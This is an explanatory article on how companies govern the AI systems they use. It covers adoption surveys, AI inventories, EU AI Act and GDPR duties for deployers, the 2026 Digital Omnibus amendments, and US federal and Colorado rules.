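# How companies govern the AI they use: law, ethics, accountability and the proposals for one framework

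## How companies put AI into their operations

AI governance is the set of rules, roles, checks and records a company uses to decide how it uses artificial intelligence (AI) and who answers for the results. Most companies that need it use AI but do not develop it. Banks, retailers, hospitals and other employers use software, usually from an outside supplier, to rank job applicants, score borrowers, answer customers or draft documents. Several laws, voluntary standards and ethical principles apply to these uses. Different bodies wrote them at different times, so they overlap in some places and conflict in others.

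Schneider, Abraham and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses*, defined AI governance from the company's side, as the rules, practices and processes which ensure that a company's AI "sustains and extends the organization's strategies and objectives". They stress collaboration between departments, a formal framework for managing AI, treatment of AI as a strategic asset, clarity about who makes decisions and how, written policies and standards, and monitoring of compliance. This definition is narrower than what most regulators have in mind, because it covers a wrongly rejected job applicant, for example, only so far as the rejection affects the company's own aims. Their division of the subject into data, model and system is still useful. The model has learned patterns from examples and produces a score or a text. The system is the model together with the screens,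 databases and other software around it. A company that buys a system often sees neither the model nor the data behind it.

The terms "provider" and "deployer", used throughout this subject, come from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The provider develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. If a supermarket chain shortlists cashiers with a software firm's CV-ranking program, the software firm is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. The software firm knows how it trained and tested the model, but only the supermarket knows whom it turned away and how far its managers trusted the ranking. A company can hold both roles, as a bank does when it develops its own credit-scoring system and uses it to decide on loans.

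The supermarket also shows how legal compliance, ethics and governance differ. Legal compliance means meeting rules that a regulator or court can enforce. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Governance Framework*, a guide for in-house lawyers, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to carry out a bias audit, which tests whether a tool favours some groups over others, before they use AI in employment decisions. A New York branch that skips the audit breaks the law. Ethics concerns what the company ought to do, whether or not a rule requires it. In some places the chain may be free to reject people without anyone reading their applications, but whether it should is an ethical question. Governance is how the chain settles such questions and checks the outcome. For example, the head of recruitment signs off the tool, a named analyst compares rejection rates every quarter, and somebody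 has the authority to switch the tool off. Having one of the three doesn't guarantee the others, since a company can comply with the law by luck without any governance, or efficiently govern a practice that is unethical.

### Four routes into a company

Statistical offices sort companies by how they obtain AI. The Czech Statistical Office's *The number of enterprises acquiring the AI software or systems* lists systems developed by a company's own staff, systems that an outside supplier tailors to the company, and existing commercial tools, which the buyer may then adapt. Buying was the most common choice in 2021, when 53% of the EU enterprises that used AI had purchased ready-to-use commercial software, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). That figure predates ChatGPT, and the categories leave out AI features that appear in software the company already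 owns and tools that employees start using on their own, both of which are important for governance.

When a company buys an AI tool, a department requests it, a budget holder approves it, and the procurement and legal teams negotiate the terms. This route leaves the best record, with a contract, an invoice and usually a security questionnaire. Bloomberg Law advises companies to review the indemnification clauses (the seller's promise to cover certain losses), confirm that insurance covers AI-related claims such as copyright or privacy breaches, and write any regulatory requirements into the contract. Buyers tend not to test the tool on their own cases. The accuracy figures in a sales presentation come from the provider's data, and a ranking tool that treated the provider's test group evenly may not do so with the buyer's own job applicants.

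AI can enter a company through an update to software it already uses. The update might let an email suite summarise messages or a personnel database rank candidates. An IT administrator switches the feature on, or the provider does so by default. There may be no new contract or invoice, only a setting in the administrator's console and a line in the release notes. The feature does not go through the purchase review, because that took place when the company first bought the software. A privacy team that approved a database for storing applications, for example, never considered whether it should rank them.

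Some companies build their own applications on another firm's large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. A product manager or lead engineer decides to build the application, and a team of engineers writes it. The application sends text to the model, and the company pays by the amount of text. The team leaves a detailed technical record (source code, access keys, cloud bills) but often writes little or nothing about what the application is for and whom it affects. The application gets no independent review, since the people who built it also test it, and they mostly test whether it works. When the supplier moves customers to a new version of the model, the application may behave differently even though nobody in the company has changed its code.

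**Staff use without approval.** An employee pastes a customer's complaint into a free chatbot and asks for a polite reply. The employee alone decides to do this and skips every check, and the only record is in a personal account that the company cannot open. People in the trade call this "shadow AI", and its extent is hard to establish. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reported that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function around the turn of 2026, while workers used it for job tasks in 23% of firms. Some of that task use happened in firms that had not formally adopted AI. The five-point gap does not measure unapproved use, because a manager may be happy for staff to use a chatbot without thinking of it as something the firm does, and some firms have adopted AI that their workers do not use.

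Surveys of specialists give different results. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs. Ninety percent believed that employees in their organisation used AI, but only 38% said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. Another 30% reported a limited policy and 25% no active policy. Firms that employ auditors and privacy officers are probably better organised than most, so the share of all firms without a policy may well be higher. Where there is no policy, it is unclear what "unapproved" use means, since nobody has approved or forbidden anything.

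Bloomberg Law describes the main choice in an AI policy as either allowing only company-approved tools or permitting public ones while forbidding staff to enter proprietary code or sensitive client data. The policy also has to settle which devices it covers. Blocking AI tools on company laptops does not stop employees from using them on their phones, and a strict ban without a decent approved alternative seems likely to move some of the use there, where the company cannot see it.

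### How many companies and workers use AI

About a quarter of American businesses with employees now use AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, conducted every two weeks, 25.0% said they had used it in at least one business function in the previous two weeks for the period ending 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running tabulation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averaged six successive surveys up to early October and found a rate of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, against 21% to 24% for every size group below 50. Use varies as much by industry as by size. In May, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reported rates of 39.7% for the information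 sector, 33.9% for finance and insurance, and around 14% for retail.

In the European Union, 20.0% of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which uses data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Rates varied widely between countries, with Denmark at 42.0% and Romania at 5.2% (Cyprus Mail, 2025). The American and European percentages cover different populations of firms, because Eurostat leaves out enterprises with fewer than ten employees and the Census Bureau includes them.

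The polling company Gallup is the best current source on workers' use of AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. The figure for "AI use at work" can therefore be anywhere from 16% to 53%, depending on how often someone must use AI to be counted. In the same poll, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, and 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. Gallup's page later restates the 49% of employees as 49% of organisations, which is a different quantity.

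Estimates of AI adoption can differ widely and all be correct, because they count different things. Suppose an economy has ten firms, nine with 10 employees each and one with 910, and only the big one uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers are employed at a firm that does. If 300 people at the big firm use it, 30% of workers use AI. Jobs in the US are also concentrated in large firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026), reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and have 56.2% of the jobs. It compares four estimates from late 2025: 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) for their jobs, 54% of the workforce was employed at firms that used large language models, and 78% at firms that used AI of any sort.

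Allen thought the spread was probably due mainly to sampling and to whether surveys counted firms or workers. The Census working paper casts some doubt on this, because weighting its survey by employment raised the share from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Much of the remaining gap must come from who answers and exactly what they are asked. The 78% comes from senior executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed executives, nearly 6,000 in four countries, and found that 69% of firms used AI. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in a government form, but they may also feel some pressure to report AI use, a possible bias that Allen raises.

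The wording of a survey question has a large effect on the reported rate of AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and Willison notes that around 12% of the largest firms said yes in September of that year. A few months after the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", the figure was around 30%. The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", an order announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Bureau now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets. The headline rate hardly changed, but more businesses answered that they did not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026).

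Some of that uncertainty predates the new wording, since by Allen's count about 10% to 11% of respondents already gave the same answer in late 2025. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp (2026) reported for Gallup that one in five employees were unsure whether their organisation had integrated AI tools. An employee can reasonably not know this, but the gap is more serious for the company, because it cannot check AI systems it has not listed.

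### The AI inventory

An AI inventory is a company's register of the AI systems it uses, with their purposes and owners, usually kept in a spreadsheet or small database. The company first has to decide which systems to include. Listing every spam filter would add thousands of useless lines, but listing only chatbots would leave out older scoring models used to decide who gets a loan. A workable approach is to list anything that learned from data and affects people or business decisions, with a single line for each trivial case.

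The company then searches for the AI it uses. No single method finds everything, because the four routes leave different traces. Contracts, invoices and expense claims show which tools were purchased. Someone has to check each product's administrator settings and release notes to find AI features inside existing software. Source code, access keys and cloud bills reveal in-house applications that call an outside model. Network and sign-in logs show which AI websites employees visit from company machines, but not what they do on their phones. To learn about that, the company has to ask its staff, who are more likely to answer truthfully if it promises not to punish them.

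Each system then gets an entry. A useful one contains:

- the name and version of the system, its provider and, where known, the underlying model;
- the purpose, in a sentence specific enough to be wrong;
- the owner, meaning a named person in the business and not "IT";
- the data that goes in and the people whom the output affects;
- what happens to the output, including whether a person reviews it before anyone acts;
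- the countries and states of use, the legal risk class, and the tests and approvals so far;
- how to switch the system off, and what the business does without it.

The company then keeps the inventory up to date. Staff add new tools through a request form, and owners confirm their entries at fixed intervals. A retired system stays in the inventory with an end date, because someone may complain a year later about a decision it influenced.

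Companies need these fields to meet later duties. Whether a law applies depends on the purpose, the place and the people affected. Bias auditors need to know which decisions to test. If a provider announces a fault, the company must find every department that uses the product, and if an applicant complains, it must know which version ranked the application that day. The off switch is a reasonable precaution, since 56% of respondents to an ISACA poll did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding one.

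An entry can be accurate when it is written and false six months later, even if the software has not changed. For example, a company might buy a tool that ranks enquiries from business customers by how well each matches a written description of a good buyer. A recruiter with a large pile of applications might then borrow a login, replace the description with a job advertisement and upload the CVs.

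| Field | The entry at purchase | The facts six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Rank enquiries from business buyers | Rank job applicants |
| Owner | Head of sales | Nobody |
| People affected | Buyers at other companies | Applicants |
| Data going in | Enquiry emails | CVs, with schooling, career gaps and clues to age |
| Use of the output | Sales staff phone the top of the list first | The recruiter reads only the top twenty |
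| Risk class | Low | High-risk in the EU, where hiring is on the legal list |
| Tests | Share of top-ranked enquiries that became sales | None on applicants |

Every row is now wrong, and the searches would not have caught the change because the invoice, the website in the network logs and the code are all the same as before. Under European law, a change of purpose like this can even turn the deployer into the provider. The practical remedy is to approve a tool only for a specific purpose, so that one product with three uses has three entries and the recruiter's idea counts as a new request. This works less well for general chatbots, whose purpose can change with every question an employee types. For these, a company can do little more than list the permitted and forbidden uses and ask again from time to time how the chatbot is being used.

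### One system, several rulebooks

If the recruiter does file the request, it goes to several teams. Bloomberg Law recommends an oversight committee with members from law, data privacy, intellectual property, technology, human resources, marketing and procurement. The employment lawyer considers discrimination law, including the Illinois rule that bars employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. The privacy officer asks why the tool needs a full CV and when the company will delete it. The security team asks who can log in and where the provider stores the files. The risk manager scores the likelihood and cost of failure on the same scale the company uses for fires and fraud.

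Some of the teams' demands repeat one another, so the provider receives four questionnaires that ask where the data goes. Other demands conflict. The lawyer needs applicants' sex and ethnicity to test whether the tool disadvantages women or ethnic minorities, but the privacy officer would rather the company did not collect them. The security team wants to keep detailed logs, and the privacy officer wants them deleted. Each team also writes its own description of the tool and rates it separately, often with no rule for whose rating prevails.

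Euronews (2026) reported that lack of expertise, privacy concerns and legal uncertainty were the main barriers to AI use among European businesses, and that EU policymakers were trying to remove overlaps between the rules on AI and on data protection. Meanwhile, each company has to reconcile the rules itself for every system, with teams that may never have compared their review forms. Proposals for a unified framework aim to replace the teams' separate reviews with one list of controls (specific actions that reduce a risk or meet a rule) and one set of records that every team can use.

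## What European law requires of companies that use AI

For a company in the European Union, most of the duties that such a list must cover come from two laws. The AI Act regulates AI systems, whether or not they handle personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, regulates any use of personal data. An AI tool that ranks CVs falls under both.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable and some of the rules. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. Older guides give the wrong dates for the heaviest duties and describe a stricter duty to train staff than the one that now exists. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's working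 copy, shows the full Act with the changes merged in.

The Act applies to deployers based in the EU, and to deployers elsewhere if anyone uses the output of their AI system in the EU. It therefore covers a Chicago retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for its shop in Lyon. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes does not count as a deployer. National governments may keep or pass stronger protections for workers, so employers in some countries have further duties.

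### Four levels of risk

The Act sorts AI by the harm it could do. The European Commission's guide *AI Act* describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Unacceptable uses are illegal. High-risk uses are legal but carry many duties for both provider and deployer. At the limited level, companies mainly have to tell people when they are dealing with AI or looking at material it produced. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties. The levels can overlap, so a high-risk system may also need a notice that AI is involved.

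One reason an AI system can count as high-risk is that it performs a safety function in a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs a safety check by an outside body. The 2026 amendments narrowed this category, so software that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger someone. They also took machinery out of the category for now, with separate rules for AI in machines still to come.

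The second reason matters to far more companies. Annex III of the Act lists uses that are high-risk whatever the product. The ones a private company is most likely to meet are:

- recruitment, including targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates;
- staff management, meaning decisions on promotion, dismissal or terms of work, the allocation of tasks by behaviour or personality, and the monitoring of performance;
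- credit scoring of individuals, though not fraud detection;
- risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance;
- admissions, grading and exam monitoring in education and training;
- emotion recognition, where it is legal at all.

A system on this list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people, for example because it does a narrow clerical task such as converting CVs into one format. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things like their performance at work or their finances. A program that ranks applicants profiles them, so it remains high-risk. The provider decides whether the exception applies, and must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. A careful buyer will ask for that document, because if the provider is wrong, the buyer is running a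 high-risk system without the safeguards.

### Duties that already apply

Article 5 of the AI Act bans nine practices by the Commission's count. Some mostly concern the police, such as live facial recognition in public places, but a business could easily engage in others. Companies may not use AI to infer the emotions of their staff, except for medical or safety reasons. They may not use it to manipulate people, or to exploit weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty, in ways that distort people's choices and are likely to do them significant harm. They also may not use it to deduce someone's race, religion, union membership or sexual orientation from their face or voice, or to build a face-recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Finally, they may not use it to score people on their behaviour over time and then treat them badly in an unrelated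 setting because of their score.

Small differences in use can decide whether a practice is legal. A call centre that analyses its agents' voices for signs of irritation breaks the law. If it analyses the callers' voices instead, the practice is legal, but the system is high-risk and the company has to tell the callers about it.

The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that generates realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends on its purpose. A company that uses an image generator for its advertising does not break the ban merely because the generator has weak safeguards, or because it once produces such an image by accident. The provider breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images and the provider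 has no reasonable safeguards against them. A retailer that commissions a virtual fitting room and offers it under its own name is a provider, so it needs safeguards that stop customers from using it to undress people in photographs.

Article 4 covers AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff who worked with AI had enough of this knowledge. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures that support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. EU legislators argued that the earlier, stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones most. The measures must still fit the staff's existing knowledge, the setting and the people the system affects. For example, a recruiter who works from ranked CVs needs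 to know what the score measures and when it tends to be wrong, which a general video about AI is unlikely to explain. White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, advised companies to keep records of the measures they take.

Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. Those whose generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to do so. A company that buys a finished customer-service chatbot can expect the supplier to have built in a notice that it is AI. A company that builds its own chatbot on another firm's model and runs it under its own name is the provider, and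 must add the notice itself.

Deployers have their own transparency duties. They must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them or sort them into groups by biometric data. They must also disclose deepfakes, which under the Act can show objects and places as well as people, provided the result would look authentic. A hotel that uses AI to add a sea view to a photograph of a real room therefore has to label the picture. AI-written text needs a label only when the company publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, so ordinary product descriptions don't need one. Text is also exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

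### High-risk systems from December 2027

A company that uses an AI system is a "deployer" under the EU AI Act, and its heaviest duties are in Article 26. For the uses listed in Annex III, those duties start on 2 December 2027. A supermarket chain that uses a software firm's program to shortlist cashiers will have to meet most of them.

The chain will have to follow the provider's instructions for using the program and take practical steps to make sure its staff do too. If the instructions warn that the ranking is unreliable for people with foreign qualifications, the chain needs a way to pull out those applications and read them by hand. It also has to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Authority may be the hardest of these to provide. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to depart from the ranking lacks that authority.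 Even under good conditions, overseers may not catch many errors.

To the extent that the chain controls the data that go into the program, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the program's purpose. Suppose it uploads the records of its best cashiers to show the program what to look for, and nearly all of these cashiers are under 30 and work in city-centre shops. The program may then mark down older applicants in small towns, and the fault would lie with the chain's data.

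The chain has to monitor the program while using it. If it has reason to think that the program endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the program and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so the chain could have to report evidence that the program had unlawfully rejected women.

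Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. If the logs sit on the provider's servers, the deployer has a lighter legal duty but may have no records to show when an applicant complains, so it is better to agree on access in the purchase contract. Banks and other financial firms can meet the monitoring duty through the internal controls that financial law already requires, and can keep the logs with their existing records.

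Finally, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. It must also inform people if the system makes or helps make decisions about them, so the chain should tell applicants about the program even if a manager reads every application.

Article 86 gives a related right to people who suffer a significant adverse decision that a deployer based on the output of a system on the Annex III list. They can ask for a clear explanation of the part AI played and of the main elements of the decision. Telling someone only their rank would hardly be enough. The article is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, so on paper it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it before then.

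Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not apply to most private employers, so the supermarket will not need an assessment for its CV-ranking program. A bank will need one for its credit-scoring system but usually not for its hiring tool.

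The assessment describes the process in which the company will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what the company will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The company sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the Commission's AI Office has to develop, and updates them when the facts change. The 2026 amendments removed some duplication by letting a company that has already written a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data, refer to the relevant parts or copy them.

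### How a deployer becomes a provider

Providers of high-risk systems have far more duties than deployers. They have to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, show that the system conforms to the Act, register it, and keep a signed declaration of conformity for ten years. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all of these duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

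The recruiter who used a sales tool to rank CVs is an example of the third. The provider defines a system's intended purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and here that purpose did not include hiring. Once the company ranks applicants with the tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it wrote none of the code, and the original supplier is no longer the provider of that system.

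The supplier then normally has to help by handing over documentation, explaining known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But it owes no help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and suppliers of general business software have a strong incentive to say so in their terms. The company would then have to document the training of a model it has never seen, so in practice it would have to stop using the product that way.

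Article 25 also expressly covers general-purpose systems, so an employee who asks an ordinary chatbot to sort applications could raise the same problem. It is less clear whether the company has changed the system's purpose if one employee does this on their own initiative. No court has decided this, because the article does not yet apply to the uses on the list.

### Dates and fines

| Date | What takes effect for companies that use AI |
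|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; AI literacy duty, softer since 27 July 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI output |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses on the Annex III list, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices |

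National authorities impose the fines on deployers. The maximum is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is €35 million or 7% for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of Article 26, the transparency rules or the provider's duties. It is €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information in reply to a request.

For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The amendments extended this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the small-business category, except for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can now be fined at most €3 million for ignoring Article 26, down from €15 million under the earlier rule, but still up to €35 million for a banned practice.

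The Act does not list breaches of Articles 4 and 27 among those subject to these maximums. National governments must set penalties for any breach, so the penalty for skipping staff training or the impact assessment depends on the country.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

The GDPR already covers much of what the AI Act will require for hiring and lending. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak legal basis in hiring, because applicants can hardly refuse. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their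 side and contest the decision.

Companies long avoided Article 22 by keeping a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made that harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise the agency would escape the rule and the lender would be unable to explain the result.

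The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning seems to apply to hiring too. If software ranks 300 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 20, no person considers the other 280. For them the ranking is the decision, and the recruiter's involvement is unlikely to take it outside Article 22.

In February 2025 the Court decided what people are entitled to learn about such a decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing an algorithm or mathematical formula was not enough, because few people could understand it. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to submit the material to the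 regulator or court, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. A deployer can hardly meet this standard unless its contract obliges the provider to supply the explanation.

Rejected applicants already have rights under the GDPR, despite the delay of the AI Act. If software alone turned them down, they can demand an explanation and a human review. They have less to rely on if a manager rejected them after genuinely considering an AI assessment. The AI Act will entitle these applicants to notice and an explanation, but only from December 2027. Companies that breach the GDPR rights already face heavy fines, of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

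The 2026 amendments also eased the conflict between bias testing and privacy. The GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use these data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers, and to systems that are not high-risk, where it is strictly necessary. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict and secure access, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. No other party may have access, so an outside auditor probably could not work on the raw data. Sex and age do not have this special protection, so a company can test for bias on those grounds under the ordinary rules.

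The GDPR has not changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it in the same package as the AI changes, but White & Case explain that the EU split off the AI part and hurried it through before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. The rest, including the GDPR amendments, needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that governments rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. They accepted the use of sensitive data in biometric verification and in training AI models, with new safeguards.

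Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its talks have paused after a split inside the European People's Party, the largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 report from Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation. One of the Commission's proposals would let a company claim that an automated decision is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Unless that proposal becomes law, the Court's interpretation of Article 22 continues to apply.

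### The dispute over the delay

The Commission argued that the high-risk duties should be postponed because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were not ready, and neither were many of the national bodies that supervise and certify systems. Companies would have had the same duties but no agreed way to meet them, a heavier burden than the EU had planned for. Parliament and the Council adopted this argument in the opening paragraphs of Regulation 2026/1744. The whole package was also promoted for its savings, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) put at €5 billion by 2029.

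This argument is stronger for providers than for deployers. A software firm can reasonably ask what "sufficiently representative" training data means before it certifies a product. A supermarket does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that a program ranks them, or to keep logs for six months. Deployers depend on the provider's instructions, and providers may not be able to write good ones until the standards exist. But the EU could have let the notice duties start on time and postponed the rest.

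In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and calls the amendments to it "more cosmetic than real". For deployers this is largely accurate, because the amendments left the duties in Article 26 unchanged and delayed their start by sixteen months. White & Case also expect the extension to give companies more time without materially reducing the work. On this view, a company that stops preparing until late 2027 will have the same work to do in less time.

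Civil-society groups think the EU has loosened its rules too much. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) describes industry complaining that deregulation was too slow and digital-rights groups that it went too far. Much of the digital-rights groups' complaint is about the GDPR proposals, which are not law. In *AI*, the Austrian privacy group noyb accused governments of creating "massive loopholes for AI" with their October position. In November, a coalition that includes the French human rights league (LDH) urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

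A study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that those proposals would weaken employees' data protection rights, as Turki (2026) reported in *Digitaler Omnibus*. Uber drivers have used GDPR requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. Without such requests, workers would find it harder to discover what an employer's software had done with their data.

The AI amendments did reduce protection by exempting more existing systems from the high-risk rules. Under Article 111, those rules apply to a system that was already on the market or in use before their starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The EU moved the starting date for hiring and credit tools from August 2026 to December 2027, so systems launched in those sixteen months now gain the exemption too. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private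 companies have no such deadline. Providers update software often, and some updates will be significant enough to end the exemption. Until then, a company that ranks applicants with a program launched in November 2027 may owe them nothing under Article 26, while a competitor using a program launched a month later owes them every duty in that article.

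## What the United States and other countries require

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act. A Chicago retailer that uses software to rank job applicants must follow federal discrimination laws written decades before the software, along with any relevant laws in the states and cities where it hires. Congress has passed no general law on how companies use AI, though dozens of AI bills were before its two chambers in September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

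State legislatures have filled some of the gap, mostly by adding to existing laws. Illinois amended its civil rights act, California extended its privacy law, and Colorado rewrote part of its consumer protection act. The same program for ranking applicants can therefore fall under discrimination law in one state and privacy law in another, with different definitions, regulators and notices to applicants.

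### Older federal laws

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more employees to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate acts cover age and disability. None of these acts mentions AI, but an employer that unlawfully turns women down is liable whether a manager or a program made the decision.

An employer can break Title VII without meaning to, by using a neutral-looking practice that shuts out one group much more than another. Lawyers call this disparate impact. If a program marks applicants down for gaps in their employment, and 60 of 100 men get through but only 30 of 100 women, the employer has to show that the criterion relates to the job and is necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the women can still win by proving that it refused to adopt a less harmful alternative that would have served it as well.

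Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must also notify them, normally within 30 days, and either give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. The regulations do not allow the lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. To comply, a lender that uses a complicated model has to work out which factors lowered that applicant's score.

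### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado was the first state to go well beyond this. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit or health care. Deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful impact as well as unlawful intent. They also had to:

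- run a risk management programme, and review it regularly;
- write an impact assessment for each system at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- check every year that the system was not discriminating;
- publish a statement about the systems they used and how they managed the risks;
- notify people beforehand and, after an adverse decision, give the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where feasible;
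- report any discrimination they discovered to the state attorney general within 90 days.

The law presumed that a company that did all of this had used reasonable care. It also gave a company a defence against the attorney general if the company found and fixed a violation itself and otherwise followed a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This made the law a convenient test case for designers of unified frameworks.

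The sponsors presented the act as a set of "reasonable standards for transparency and accountability" in the press release *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (Manny for Colorado, 2024). The better argument for it is probably that only the company can see the problem, because an employer can compare the results of all its applicants and a rejected applicant knows about only one rejection. The law firm Lathrop GPM recounts that critics in business objected to the breadth of the risk-management and assessment duties. Deployers usually cannot inspect the models they buy, so many would have had to assess a product largely on its provider's word. The act partly met the objection about small firms by exempting those with fewer than 50 full-time staff from the programme, the assessments and the public statement if they did not train the system on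 their own data and met some other conditions.

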